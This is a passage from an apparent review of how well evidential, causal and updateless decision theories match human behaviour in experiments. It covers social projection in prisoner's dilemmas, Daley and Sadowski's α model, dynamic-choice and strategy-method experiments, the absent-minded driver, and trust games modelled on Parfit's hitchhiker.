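The social psychologist Joachim Krueger has argued that people cooperate for evidential reasons and are right to. In *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012), he, DiDonato and Freestone propose that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation as they do. A self-interested player who believes this may expect to do better by cooperating, as with a near-copy.

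Krueger and his colleagues build on an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that projection is statistically sound. A person's own choice is one observation of how people choose, and sometimes it is the only one she has. If she starts out thinking every rate of cooperation is equally likely, her own choice should lead her to expect that two-thirds of others will choose the same way. In the game with payoffs of 25, 20, 10 and 5, this expectation would make her exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting under EDT. But her choice is weak evidence if she already knows a lot about other players. If she had seen 60 of 100 strangers cooperate, her estimate of the cooperation rate would be only one percentage point higher if she cooperated than if she defected.

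Critics object that this is magical thinking, since players act independently. Krueger and his colleagues reply that the objection confuses two correlations. Across pairs of strangers who have already chosen, the two players' choices are uncorrelated. But a player who hasn't yet chosen doesn't know how common cooperation is, so she can reasonably expect more cooperation from the other player if she cooperates than if she defects. On this account, her choice can be evidence of the other player's choice without influencing it. Defenders of EDT and CDT would still disagree about whether a rational player should act on such evidence.

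To test projection against rival explanations, the three researchers ran three studies using a modified prisoner's dilemma. According to Busemeyer and Pothos (2012), in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants advised an imaginary player whether to cooperate or defect, and judged how rational and moral such players were. Projection predicted their answers better than theories based on morality, reciprocity, concern for others or team loyalty. Busemeyer and Pothos find this support convincing. However, people may advise others for reasons that don't influence their own choices when their own money is at stake.

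In the third experiment of *Perceptions of Self and Other*, a 2007 paper by Krueger and Acevedo, players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, independently of concerns about reputation and self-image. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* adds that social projection theory correctly predicts that cooperation will vary with the payoffs. This support is limited, because a smaller temptation to defect should also make cooperation more attractive to people who care about the other player.

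Krueger and his colleagues also take his theory to suggest that believing in determinism should make people more willing to cooperate, by freeing them from the demands of conventional rationality. The evidence so far does not support this. Naito and Shirado found no link between belief in determinism and people's choices in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential argument is similar.

Busemeyer and Pothos mainly object that the theories reviewed by Krueger and his colleagues don't readily explain the disjunction effect. They regard the effect as a violation of classical probability, because the rate of cooperation when the other player's move is unknown should be an average of the two rates when it is known. But it should be an average only if learning the move changes nothing else about the decision. Under EDT, players who learn the move can no longer treat their own choice as evidence of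 it, so projection can explain the effect with ordinary probabilities.

Busemeyer and Pothos prefer a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In this model, the payoffs favour defection, while a second influence, which the two researchers now identify with social projection, makes players' beliefs and actions consistent with each other. An early version by Busemeyer and colleagues used four adjustable parameters to fit three cooperation rates, so its good fit is little evidence that the model is right.

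### Which comes first, the choice or the projection?

Cooperators generally expect more cooperation than defectors do. Krueger's theory implies this, but it would also be true if people chose for some other reason and then assumed that others were like them. The same pattern would appear if people first predicted what others would do and then acted to match, without taking their own choice as evidence.

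An experiment by Tesar (2020), included in Busemeyer and colleagues' 2025 review, varied whether players first chose their own move or predicted the other player's. When they chose first, 65% cooperated and 52% predicted cooperation. When they predicted first, 42% cooperated and 39% predicted it. Players who chose first may have become more optimistic about others because most of them had already cooperated, as the critics would expect. But the correlation between predictions and choices was lower when the choice came first (0.26) than when the prediction did (0.36), which is the opposite of what we would expect if people made predictions mainly to justify their choices. Some of the link between expectations and choices therefore seems to exist before people choose, although reciprocity could explain it as well as evidential reasoning could.

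Toma and Woltin give direct evidence that cooperation can cause projection. In two experiments by Toma and others, participants projected their own characteristics onto a partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In later studies, participants projected only when success seemed likely and they thought their own characteristics, not the partner's, would be responsible for it. These experiments mostly concerned personality traits, so they don't show that people project their choices for the same reasons. But if hope makes people see others as similar, some cooperators may be using EDT's formula with probabilities they have inflated because they want to cooperate.

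### Do selfish people cooperate when they can't see?

The best way to separate evidential reasoning from kindness is to find people who show no kindness when their choice can't be evidence. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) provides such a test, though its purpose was different. In the study, 1,088 Germans played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player had €10 and could transfer any part of it to the other, who received double. Players first said what they expected the other to transfer and made their own transfer without knowing the other's. They then said what they would transfer in response to each possible amount from €0 to €10.

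On average, players transferred €5.94 when they did not know the other's transfer, but would have transferred only €4.72 in response to the amount they said they expected. EDT could explain this gap, because a player's transfer is evidence about the other's only while the other's is unknown. Columbus and Böhm attribute it to a change of norms. In their second study, people judged sharing equally more appropriate when the other's transfer was unknown, and matching it more appropriate when it was known. Among players whose transfers rose with the other's, the gap came from those who expected little. Evidential reasoning alone does not predict this, but the change of norms accounts for it, because matching means giving less than half only when the other's transfer is small.

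The 57 players who would have transferred nothing in response to any amount are the most informative about EDT. A selfish person following EDT would respond the same way, but might still transfer money when she didn't know the other player's choice. She would lose each euro she transferred and receive €2 for every euro the other player transferred. EDT would therefore favor transferring if each extra euro she gave made her expect at least 50 cents more from the other player. But in the first game, where the other's choice was unknown, these players transferred only about 9 cents on average.

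The 2026 experiment points in the same direction. More than a week before the games, the researchers measured participants' selfishness by how they divided money between themselves and a stranger. The 12 most selfish participants cooperated about as often with a known cooperator as with someone whose move they didn't know, while those in the middle of the scale cooperated about 7 percentage points less with the known cooperator. The selfish group is very small, but self-interested evidential choosers should have shown the larger drop.

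None of this proves that selfish people reject evidential reasons. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* proposes that people intuitively expect others to be about as cooperative as they are. If a selfish player is sure that others will defect whatever she does, her own choice gives her no evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should defect too. Columbus and Böhm asked players what they expected the other to transfer, but a test of EDT would need to ask each player what they would expect after giving everything and what they would expect after giving nothing.

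## Can the evidential part of a person's choices be measured?

A researcher could use players' choices in many different games to try to infer what they expect from others after each possible choice, instead of asking them. The economists Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski have shown how to do this in principle. Their method gives each player a single number for how strongly that player expects others to make the same choice. But altruism or a belief in magical influence can produce much the same number.

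### One number for each player

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, consider a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. A player acts as if there were a probability α that the opponent will match whatever she does, and a probability 1 − α that the opponent will choose independently. Each player gets r if both cooperate and p if both defect. Defecting gains a player x if the opponent cooperates and y if the opponent defects, so a lone defector gets r + x and a lone cooperator gets p − y. Let P be the chance that an independent opponent defects. Then

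- cooperating is worth αr + (1 − α)[P(p − y) + (1 − P)r], and
- defecting is worth αp + (1 − α)[Pp + (1 − P)(r + x)].

Subtracting the second from the first, she cooperates when

α(r − p) ≥ (1 − α)[Py + (1 − P)x].

The left side is what she gains by cooperating if the opponent matches her, and the right side is what she loses if the opponent doesn't, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose r = 3, p = 1 and x = y = 1, so that a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The condition becomes 2α ≥ 1 − α, or α ≥ 1/3. P drops out because defecting gains a player 1 whatever an independent opponent does. If the lone defector's payoff rises to 5, so that x = 2, the condition becomes 2α ≥ (1 − α)(2 − P), and her beliefs about independent opponents matter. The threshold for α is 1/2 if they all cooperate, 3/7 if half of them do and 1/3 if none do. A player with α = 0.4 would therefore cooperate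 only if she thought that at least two-thirds of independent opponents would defect, because defecting gains her less against a defector than against a cooperator.

In EDT's terms, α is the diagnostic value of her choice. Her probability that the opponent will cooperate is α + (1 − α)(1 − P) if she cooperates and (1 − α)(1 − P) if she defects, a difference of α. In Dawes's argument for projection, someone expects two-thirds of people to choose as she does, which gives her an α of 1/3. A player following CDT has an α of 0 and always defects.

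Players in the model differ in α but share a belief about how it is distributed. In each game, players with an α below some cutoff defect and those above it cooperate. P is the share of players that everyone believes to be below the cutoff.

### From choices to α

Daley and Sadowski also list five regularities, or axioms, that refer only to what people choose in different prisoner's dilemmas. Four concern individual players:

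- Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change a player's choice.
- As x and y vary continuously, a player doesn't jump from strictly preferring one act to strictly preferring the other.
- A player who is willing to defect will strictly prefer to defect if x or y rises and the other doesn't fall.
- If a player strictly prefers the same act in two games with the same r and p, she also prefers it in any game whose x and y are a weighted average of theirs.

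The fifth axiom compares players. Suppose Ann starts to defect at low temptations and Ben only at high ones. Near her switching point, Ann should respond more to x relative to y than Ben does near his. Most people still cooperate at the temptations where Ann switches, so she mainly gives up x by cooperating. At the temptations where Ben switches, most people defect, so y matters more.

The main theorem states that people's choices satisfy all five axioms if and only if the α model can reproduce them, with a distribution of α that gives every game a single equilibrium. It also states that each player's α is then unique. To find it, fix r − p at 1 and look for the combinations of x and y at which the player is indifferent. They lie on a falling straight line, y = a − bx, and

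α = a / (1 + a + b).

The slope also gives the share of people she thinks have a lower α than she does, which is 1 / (1 + b). If her line is y = 1 − x, her α is 1/3 and she thinks half of people have a lower α.

Measuring α is easier in games where x equals y, because the player's beliefs about independent opponents don't matter. An experimenter can raise x and y together until the player becomes indifferent, and then calculate α = x / (r − p + x).

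If the model is right, only one value of α fits a player's choices. The model treats players as if they held such a belief, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone does. Evidence for the axioms is uneven. Many experiments have found that cooperation falls as the temptations rise, some by following the same people across games. Continuity is hard to test with a limited number of choices. The fourth axiom has only indirect support, and Daley and Sadowski knew of no test of the fifth.

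### Predictions for other games

The values of α that fit a group's choices in prisoner's dilemmas can also be used to predict choices in other games with two players and two acts, such as hawk–dove. Suppose two doves get 2 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk facing a dove gets 3 while the dove gets 1. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both players use the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it, half of all choices are dove. At that ratio, a player with any positive α would strictly prefer dove, because two doves do better than two hawks. If nearly everyone had an α close to 0.2, about three-quarters would play dove. Experiments do find more doves than the standard equilibrium predicts.

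In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a hare 1 and a failed stag hunt 0. Standard theory allows everyone to hunt stag or everyone to hunt hare. But someone with an α above 1/3 would hunt stag even if all independent opponents hunted hare. If there are enough such people, the others will do better by hunting stag too, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag. If lone stag hunters lose a lot, the model also allows many people to choose hare. Daley and Sadowski consider this broadly in line with experiments.

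In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the model, they choose the same act when both insist on their own favourite or both give way. In both cases they miss each other and get the same payoff, so r = p and α has no effect. The model therefore makes the same prediction as the standard symmetric equilibrium, which experimental results roughly match. If players instead expected others to choose the same event as them, they would choose their own favourite more often than they do.

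These successes concern whole groups. A stricter test would measure people's α in prisoner's dilemmas and check whether those with the highest values also play dove most often.

### Projection functions and evidential equilibrium

*Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) presents a more general framework. Each player has a social projection function, which specifies what she would expect others to do for each strategy she might choose. If the function is constant, her choice is no evidence about theirs, and she reasons causally. If it is the identity function, she expects others to do exactly what she does. For a player who either cooperates or defects, these cases correspond to α = 0 and α = 1.

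A player can project onto some people and not others. Her ingroup is everyone whose expected behaviour varies with her choice, and everyone else is in her outgroup. A voter might treat her party's supporters as her ingroup and the other party's as her outgroup. By this definition, even a rival is in her ingroup if she expects the rival to do the opposite of whatever she does.

In an evidential equilibrium, each player does what is best according to her own projection function, even if her expectations turn out to be wrong. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma get 8 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player with an identity function expects her opponent to match her choice, so she compares 8 with 4 and cooperates. If her opponent reasons causally and expects her to cooperate, he compares 8 with 10 and defects.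 She gets 0 instead of the 8 she expected, but this is still an evidential equilibrium.

An evidential equilibrium is consistent if each player correctly predicts what the others do. The consistent evidential equilibria with constant projection functions are exactly the Nash equilibria. Mutual cooperation between two players with identity functions is also consistent, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Each player wrongly predicts that the other would defect if she did, but this prediction isn't tested as long as both cooperate.

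The drawback is that the framework can fit almost anything. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami show this with a game where two people each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. With suitable projection functions, any division of the whole cake that gives both people some is a consistent evidential equilibrium. Identity functions, which assume the other person will demand the same share, narrow this to an equal split, but people don't always make that assumption. Daley and Sadowski's model is easier to refute because each player must keep the same α in every game.

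What players know about one another should also limit how much they project. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond (2008) considers a large group in which only some people reason evidentially and everyone knows how many. Suppose each member gets 3 times the share of the group that cooperates, and cooperating costs 1. If 30% reason evidentially and the rest always defect, an evidential reasoner can expect at most 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 from cooperating, compared with 0 if everyone defects, so she defects too. With these payoffs, evidential reasoners have a reason to cooperate only if they make up more than a third of the group.

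### Could α be measuring kindness?

Suppose a player has no evidential beliefs but values each unit of the opponent's payoff at w units of her own. She cooperates when

w[(r − p) + Px + (1 − P)y] ≥ Py + (1 − P)x.

The rule for α can be rearranged as

α[(r − p) + Py + (1 − P)x] ≥ Py + (1 − P)x.

The two rules differ only in that x and y are swapped on the left. When x equals y, the rules are identical, and an altruist with w = 1/3 cooperates in the same games as a projector with α = 1/3. So we can't use the games in which α is easiest to measure to distinguish it from altruism.

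The rules differ when x and y differ. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Supplement to “Magical thinking”*, prove that altruism violates their axioms. When r = 3, p = 1 and x = y = 1, a strong altruist who is sure that her opponent will defect cooperates if w is at least 1/3. Raising x to 2 lowers this threshold to 1/4, since the opponent would collect the extra money. A greater temptation to defect can thus make her cooperate, contrary to the third axiom. But this happens only with the most altruistic players, in games where they expect nearly everyone to defect, so it may have gone undetected in experiments that find the usual decline in cooperation.

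The supplement also covers inequity aversion, in which people dislike unequal payoffs, and reciprocity, in which they return kindness and unkindness. In both models, people cooperate only if they think others are likely enough to do so. Universal defection is therefore always an equilibrium, and a small rise in temptation can make cooperation collapse all at once. This collapse violates continuity, one of the hardest axioms to test.

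Pleasure in cooperating is harder still to rule out. To produce the same choices as α = 1/3, the pleasure would have to be worth half of r − p, the benefit of mutual cooperation, in every game. Daley and Sadowski think it odd that the pleasure should grow with this benefit but not with the temptation the player resists. It may not be so odd if people enjoy contributing to something worthwhile. A person who gives moral weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike would also follow the formula for α.

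Changing the game may therefore be more informative than fitting models to choices in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment by Ellingsen and others (2012) in which one player chose the payoffs for both and the other had no move. More people made the selfish choice than in the ordinary game. Projection could explain this, because a projector's reasons for cooperating depend on the other player having a choice, while an altruist's don't. But reciprocity could also explain it, since a passive player can't be kind or unkind.

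### Cause or evidence?

Even if α reflected only expectations, we couldn't tell from it why people hold them. Daley and Sadowski interpret it as magical thinking, the mistaken belief that one's choice influences the opponent's, but acknowledge that evidential reasoners would make the same choices in these games. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami insist that their players know they have no influence. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) reports that the biologist Joanna Masel defends such expectations on much the same grounds as Dawes.

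The order of moves might help distinguish the two beliefs. Most people think that influence works only forwards in time, so someone who believes their choice influences the other player's should cooperate more when moving first than when moving second, even if neither player can see the other's move. Evidential reasoning alone predicts no such difference. Daley and Sadowski cite a 1998 experiment by Morris and others in which first movers cooperated more.

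*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reports a newer experiment with different results. It used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 4 and 8 units. Both are paid based on the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. A player who expects her opponent to match her should claim 8, so a belief in forward influence should raise first movers' claims. Instead, first movers claimed less than second movers, 5.57 against 6.14 on average, and 37% of them made the selfish claim that standard theory predicts, compared with 15% of second movers. The order of moves made no significant difference in a trust game. Moving first seems to have made people think more strategically in the Traveler's Dilemma, which a belief in influence doesn't explain.

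### What values do existing data suggest?

Daley and Sadowski did not estimate α for real players, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami leave open the proportions of evidential and causal reasoners. But published cooperation rates allow a rough calculation. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play a single game, and varied only the payoff from mutual cooperation. On a scale where a lone cooperator gets 0, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone defector gets 6, cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as this payoff rose from 2 to 5.

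When mutual cooperation pays 5, x and y are both 1, and the threshold is α = 0.2. When it pays 2, x is 4 and y is still 1, so the threshold is about 0.63 if players correctly expect 77% of independent opponents to defect. If projection were the only reason to cooperate, about 60% of people would have an α above 0.2 and 23% an α above 0.63. If altruism were the only reason, about 60% would have a w above 0.2 and 23% a w above 0.39.

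Players' beliefs could help decide between these readings. On the projection reading, the 23% who cooperated in the hardest game must each have thought their opponent at least 71% likely to cooperate. Altruists could have cooperated even if they thought this much less likely. Charness and colleagues report that players' average beliefs were close to actual cooperation rates, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because the beliefs of confident cooperators and pessimistic defectors could average out to the same rates.

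α also doesn't seem to be stable. Daley and Sadowski collected experiments in which people played the same dilemma many times, with strangers who changed between rounds. Cooperation often fell before levelling off above zero. In the mildest of these games, about 37% still cooperated after some 20 rounds, which by the same calculation means that only about 37% had an α above 0.16, far fewer than in the one-off games. The comparison is loose because the participants were different people. Daley and Sadowski suggest that players gradually lower their α as they discover that opponents don't match their choices.

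## Do people stick to the plan that looked best beforehand?

Games between strangers are mainly evidence about EDT. To test whether people resemble UDT, we need to observe them once they have learned how things turned out and would prefer to abandon an earlier plan. In one experiment, just over half the participants made choices that fit a plan made at the start better than any alternative. In others, people chose as if there had been no plan. But nobody else was responding to these plans, so the results are only indirect evidence about UDT. Trust games are closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, but people repay trust for several reasons that CDT accepts.

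### How a plan and a later choice come apart

An expected-utility maximiser usually has no trouble keeping to a plan. Let s be a situation the agent might face, and V(s, a) the expected utility of doing a there. The value of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σ P(s) · V(s, π(s)).

Each act appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent gets the best total by picking the best act for each situation separately. It would pick the same act on arriving in that situation, so UDT and EDT agree.

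This fails if the agent's preferences violate expected utility, because the value of a plan is then no longer a sum of this kind. It also fails if preferences change over time, as when someone decides on Monday to get up early on Friday but on Friday would rather sleep. It can also fail if other people respond to the policy, so that what the agent gets in one situation depends on what it would do in another, as in the counterfactual mugging.

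An agent following UDT chooses differently from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with stable preferences only when other people's responses matter. The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choice" for keeping to a plan even though one's own preferences have turned against it. This resembles updatelessness, since the person acts on her earlier point of view, but she could be resolute about gambles and still refuse to pay Omega.

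### A gamble in two stages

Suppose a woman has a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. At the start, planning to take the sure option gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of $4,000.

Many people prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000, yet prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect. Like the Allais preferences, it violates expected utility, because dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option is better. A woman with these preferences will plan to gamble, but once she has survived the first risk she will want the sure $3,000. What she does then depends on what type of chooser she is:

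- A naive chooser plans to gamble, doesn't foresee her change of mind, and takes the $3,000.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will take the $3,000 and plans accordingly. She might pay somebody to bind her to the gamble.
- A resolute chooser gambles, as she planned.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that such a person need not feel any conflict. If the risk she has already survived still counts when she evaluates her options, she continues to see the gamble as a 20% chance of $4,000 and to prefer it. She then behaves the same way as a resolute chooser.

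*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) split the effect into four principles and tested each with real money. People violated one of them, timing independence, which requires them to make the same choice whether they must commit themselves before the first risk or decide after surviving it. Starmer (2000) calls the result surprising because nearly all proposed models of such decisions assume timing independence. The result also counts against resolute choice, since a resolute chooser would do after the risk whatever she would have committed herself to before it.

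Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, later tested whether having survived a risk affects people's next choice. They offered people £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14. Some chose straight away. Others first faced a 75% risk of getting nothing, settled by picking either one square on a screen or six in a row. Of those who chose straight away, 56% gambled, compared with 48% of those who survived one pick and 52% of those who survived six. The differences were not statistically significant.

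The participants did have the preferences that cause the conflict. In hypothetical questions afterwards, about 53% chose an 80% chance of £12 over £8 for sure, but 88% chose a 4% chance of £12 over a 5% chance of £8. If the survivors had judged the problem from its beginning, we would expect far more than half of them to have gambled. When asked for their reasons, only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

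In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 71 participants in Rome each solved 27 problems. In every problem, they divided €40 between "left" and "right", and a random draw picked one side. They then divided the money they had put on that side between left and right again, and a second draw determined what they would earn if the computer picked that problem for payment.

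The types should act differently here. For example, consider a moderately risk-averse person who overweights small probabilities, when left has a 60% chance at every stage. If she is resolute, she puts €25.55 on left and, if left comes up, €18.33 of that on left again. If she is naive, she also puts €25.55 on left at first, but then splits that amount evenly. If she is sophisticated, she splits the money evenly both times. Hey and Panaccione also included a myopic type, who treats the first division as if it were the last. They fitted all four models to each participant's choices to find which fitted best.

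| Best-fitting type | All 71 participants | The 36 with a clearly best type | The 35 who clearly violated expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Sophisticated | 23% | 17% | 20% |
| Naive | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Myopic | 10% | 17% | 6% |

The number of resolute choosers surprised Hey and Panaccione. But participants didn't state their plans. The researchers inferred each plan from a model of the person's preferences, and for half the participants, no type of chooser fitted significantly better than the others.

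These shares are hard to reconcile with the 2010 experiment. If 55% of the survivors there had been resolute and had gambled at the 88% rate, while the others gambled at the 56% rate of people with no history, about 74% would have gambled overall, but only 50% did. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Hey and Panaccione's participants saw all the chances on the opening screen and solved 27 similar problems, which may have led them to treat the two divisions as one decision. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-examined data from 39 articles and found that the effect itself is sensitive to such details.

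In Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues' *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), the 157 participants did state their plans. They bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and the even-numbered cards had the same mix. A plan to bet on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even would win on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix. Betting on red either way would win on 66, so even someone who dislikes unknown odds had a reason to choose the blue-and-yellow plan.

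Then the participants learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. If it was odd, red would win on 33 of the 100 remaining cards, while blue might win on anywhere from 1 to 67. The plan no longer protected against unknown odds, so somebody who dislikes them would now rather bet on red. About a third of the participants showed this dislike in separate bets. Most of them abandoned the plan and chose based on what was still possible. They violated the requirement to stick to the plan about twice as often as the requirement to ignore what could no longer happen.

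### Answering in advance

Economists often have people commit to a response for every contingency, which is called the strategy method. In the alternative, called direct response, people see what has happened and then react. The strategy method makes people choose a policy, so comparing the two methods might seem an ideal test of whether people are updateless.

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 such comparisons. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. In some of the experiments, people could revise their stated plans after learning the facts, but few did. Two of 63 people changed their minds about insuring their money, as did 15% of second movers in a trust game about their planned moves.

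In one experiment in the survey, players in a cooperation game received advice to adopt a "grim trigger", which means refusing to cooperate after somebody else has failed to. The threat supports cooperation, but carrying it out can be unpleasant, so people might well regret the plan. Players who had received the advice departed from the strategy they had submitted in 8 of 30 choices, usually because they relented. Players who hadn't received it departed from theirs in 3 of 31 choices.

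Advance answers and actual choices differ most when people can punish. In one game, the second player could pay 2 marks to take 14 from a selfish first player. Of those who faced the selfish act, 42% paid, but nobody who answered in advance chose to. Anger explains the punishment better than loyalty to a policy, because the people who answered in advance declined to threaten it.

Experiments have also found a gap in the other direction in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found that responders accepted 18 percentage points more often when they responded to an actual offer than when they answered for every possible offer. The gap grew to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject". People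 stated tougher policies than they would have carried out, as an agent that updates might if it hoped to get better offers by sounding tough.

The largest comparison so far, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had more than 8,000 participants and found neither gap. People rewarded cooperation and rejected unfair offers about equally whether they answered in advance or after seeing the other player's move. When answering in advance, they rewarded defection and rejected fair offers less often, apparently because they made fewer mistakes.

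Even if people always gave the same answers under both procedures, that would not show that they are updateless. In most of these games the other player never sees the responder's policy, so each answer matters only in its own contingency, and an expected-utility maximiser who updates would also give the same answers both ways. Different answers are hard to interpret too, because the procedure can change what people think is appropriate, as Columbus and Böhm found.

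### The absent-minded driver

A plan can also come under strain because of forgetting. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined a driver who must pass two exits that look the same and who can't remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

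4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he should be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 60% confident that this is the first. If he holds that figure fixed and chooses a new p for both exits, he maximises

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

and gets p = 1/3. The plan seems to have stopped being best, although he always knew that he would reach an exit.

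Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and driving on is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, presents updateless reasoning as a solution to the puzzle, since an updateless driver never reconsiders.

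Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard experimental methods can't make people forget on demand. They tested the economist Itzhak Gilboa's version of the absent-minded driver problem, in which two people play the driver, one at each exit. When the researchers repeatedly re-paired the players at random, the players' choices strongly supported the equilibrium, which coincides with the best plan.

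Nobody in this experiment had to keep to a plan of their own, though. The players learned over many rounds to respond well to one another, and an agent that updates and then considers only its own exit would have no reason to deviate from the same probabilities. So the result fits UDT and Aumann and colleagues' driver equally well.

### Paying after the lift

Parfit's hitchhiker has to pay the driver once she is safely in town, and the driver's decision to take her there depended on whether she would. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a one-shot trust game, in which one player can make both players better off by trusting a stranger, but the stranger can then keep the gains.

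In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game in which the first player could end the game immediately, with $5 for each player. Otherwise, the second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing couldn't be sure the second had kept the $14. Some second players could send a message beforehand, and many used it to promise to roll. When second players could send messages, 67% chose to roll, compared with 44% when they couldn't.

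The people who rolled seem similar to hitchhikers who pay, but a selfish agent following UDT would roll only if first players were good enough at predicting who would roll. Suppose first players have probability r of trusting someone who will roll, and probability k of trusting someone who won't. For a second player who cares only about money, a policy of rolling is worth 5 + 5r and a policy of keeping the money is worth 5 + 9k, so rolling is better only if r is more than 1.8 times k. If first players trusted half of the people who were going to cheat them, they would have to trust more than 90% of the honest ones. Parfit's driver can discriminate that well, but a stranger with a short written message probably can't. So a selfish agent following UDT would most likely keep the $14, and the people who rolled must have had some other reason.

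The game also differs from the hitchhiker's case because the second players chose before learning whether the first player had trusted them, as if the hitchhiker had to authorise the payment while still in the desert. At that point EDT might recommend paying too, because the choice could still be evidence of being trusted.

Direct response removes that possibility, and in some experiments it makes people more generous. Brandts and Charness describe a game in which second movers who had actually received the money returned 12.6 units on average, while those who answered in advance returned 7.4. Chen and Schonger found a threefold difference, but another experiment in the survey found almost no difference between the two procedures. A selfish agent following EDT or CDT would return nothing after being trusted, and one following UDT would return the same amount under both procedures. People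 who return more once somebody has actually trusted them seem to be reciprocating a kindness.

Reciprocity doesn't explain why promises matter, because the first player's trust is equally kind with or without a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people feel guilty when they fall short of what they believe others expect of them, and that a promise raises those expectations. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), they let second players send either a ready-made promise or no message. People then behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. This mostly fits the guilt account, if a ready-made promise raises expectations less than one in the sender's own words, but they also found some sign that people dislike lying itself.

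Vanberg's *Why do people keep their promises?* (2008) separated the promise from the expectation by switching some players' partners after the messages. A player could then face someone who expected good treatment because another player had promised it. Expectations did not account for the effect of promises, and Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. But guilt could still be why they keep promises, if people feel guilty only about disappointing hopes they raised themselves.

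Reputation seems less important in these games. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a replication of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment that used a double-blind procedure, so that participants did not have to worry about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results. Participants could still have brought a habit of protecting their reputation into the laboratory.

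Guilt, gratitude and a wish to keep one's word all make a person prefer to pay once she is in town, so CDT and EDT also recommend paying. To find updateless motives, an experimenter could have a program predict each second player's choice from a questionnaire and show the prediction to the first player. The second player would learn how accurate the program was only after being trusted. UDT implies that people should repay more often when the program is accurate, while guilt and gratitude give no obvious reason to do so.

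### Personal rules

Sometimes the other party to a plan is oneself at a later time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from the finding that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola, so that a reward of size A after a delay D is worth

A / (1 + kD).

Suppose k is 1, D is measured in days, and a man values an evening of drinking at 6 and a clear head the next day at 10, before discounting. A day before the evening, drinking is worth 6/2 = 3 to him and the clear head 10/3 = 3.33, so he plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, drinking is worth 6 and the clear head only 10/2 = 5, so he drinks. If he decides afresh each evening, he will drink every night despite having planned the day before to stay sober.

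Suppose instead that he sees tonight as a test case. If he drinks tonight, he expects to drink on the next three evenings too, and if he abstains, he expects to abstain on all of them. Seen from tonight, the two series are worth

- drinking: 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5
- abstaining: 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.83

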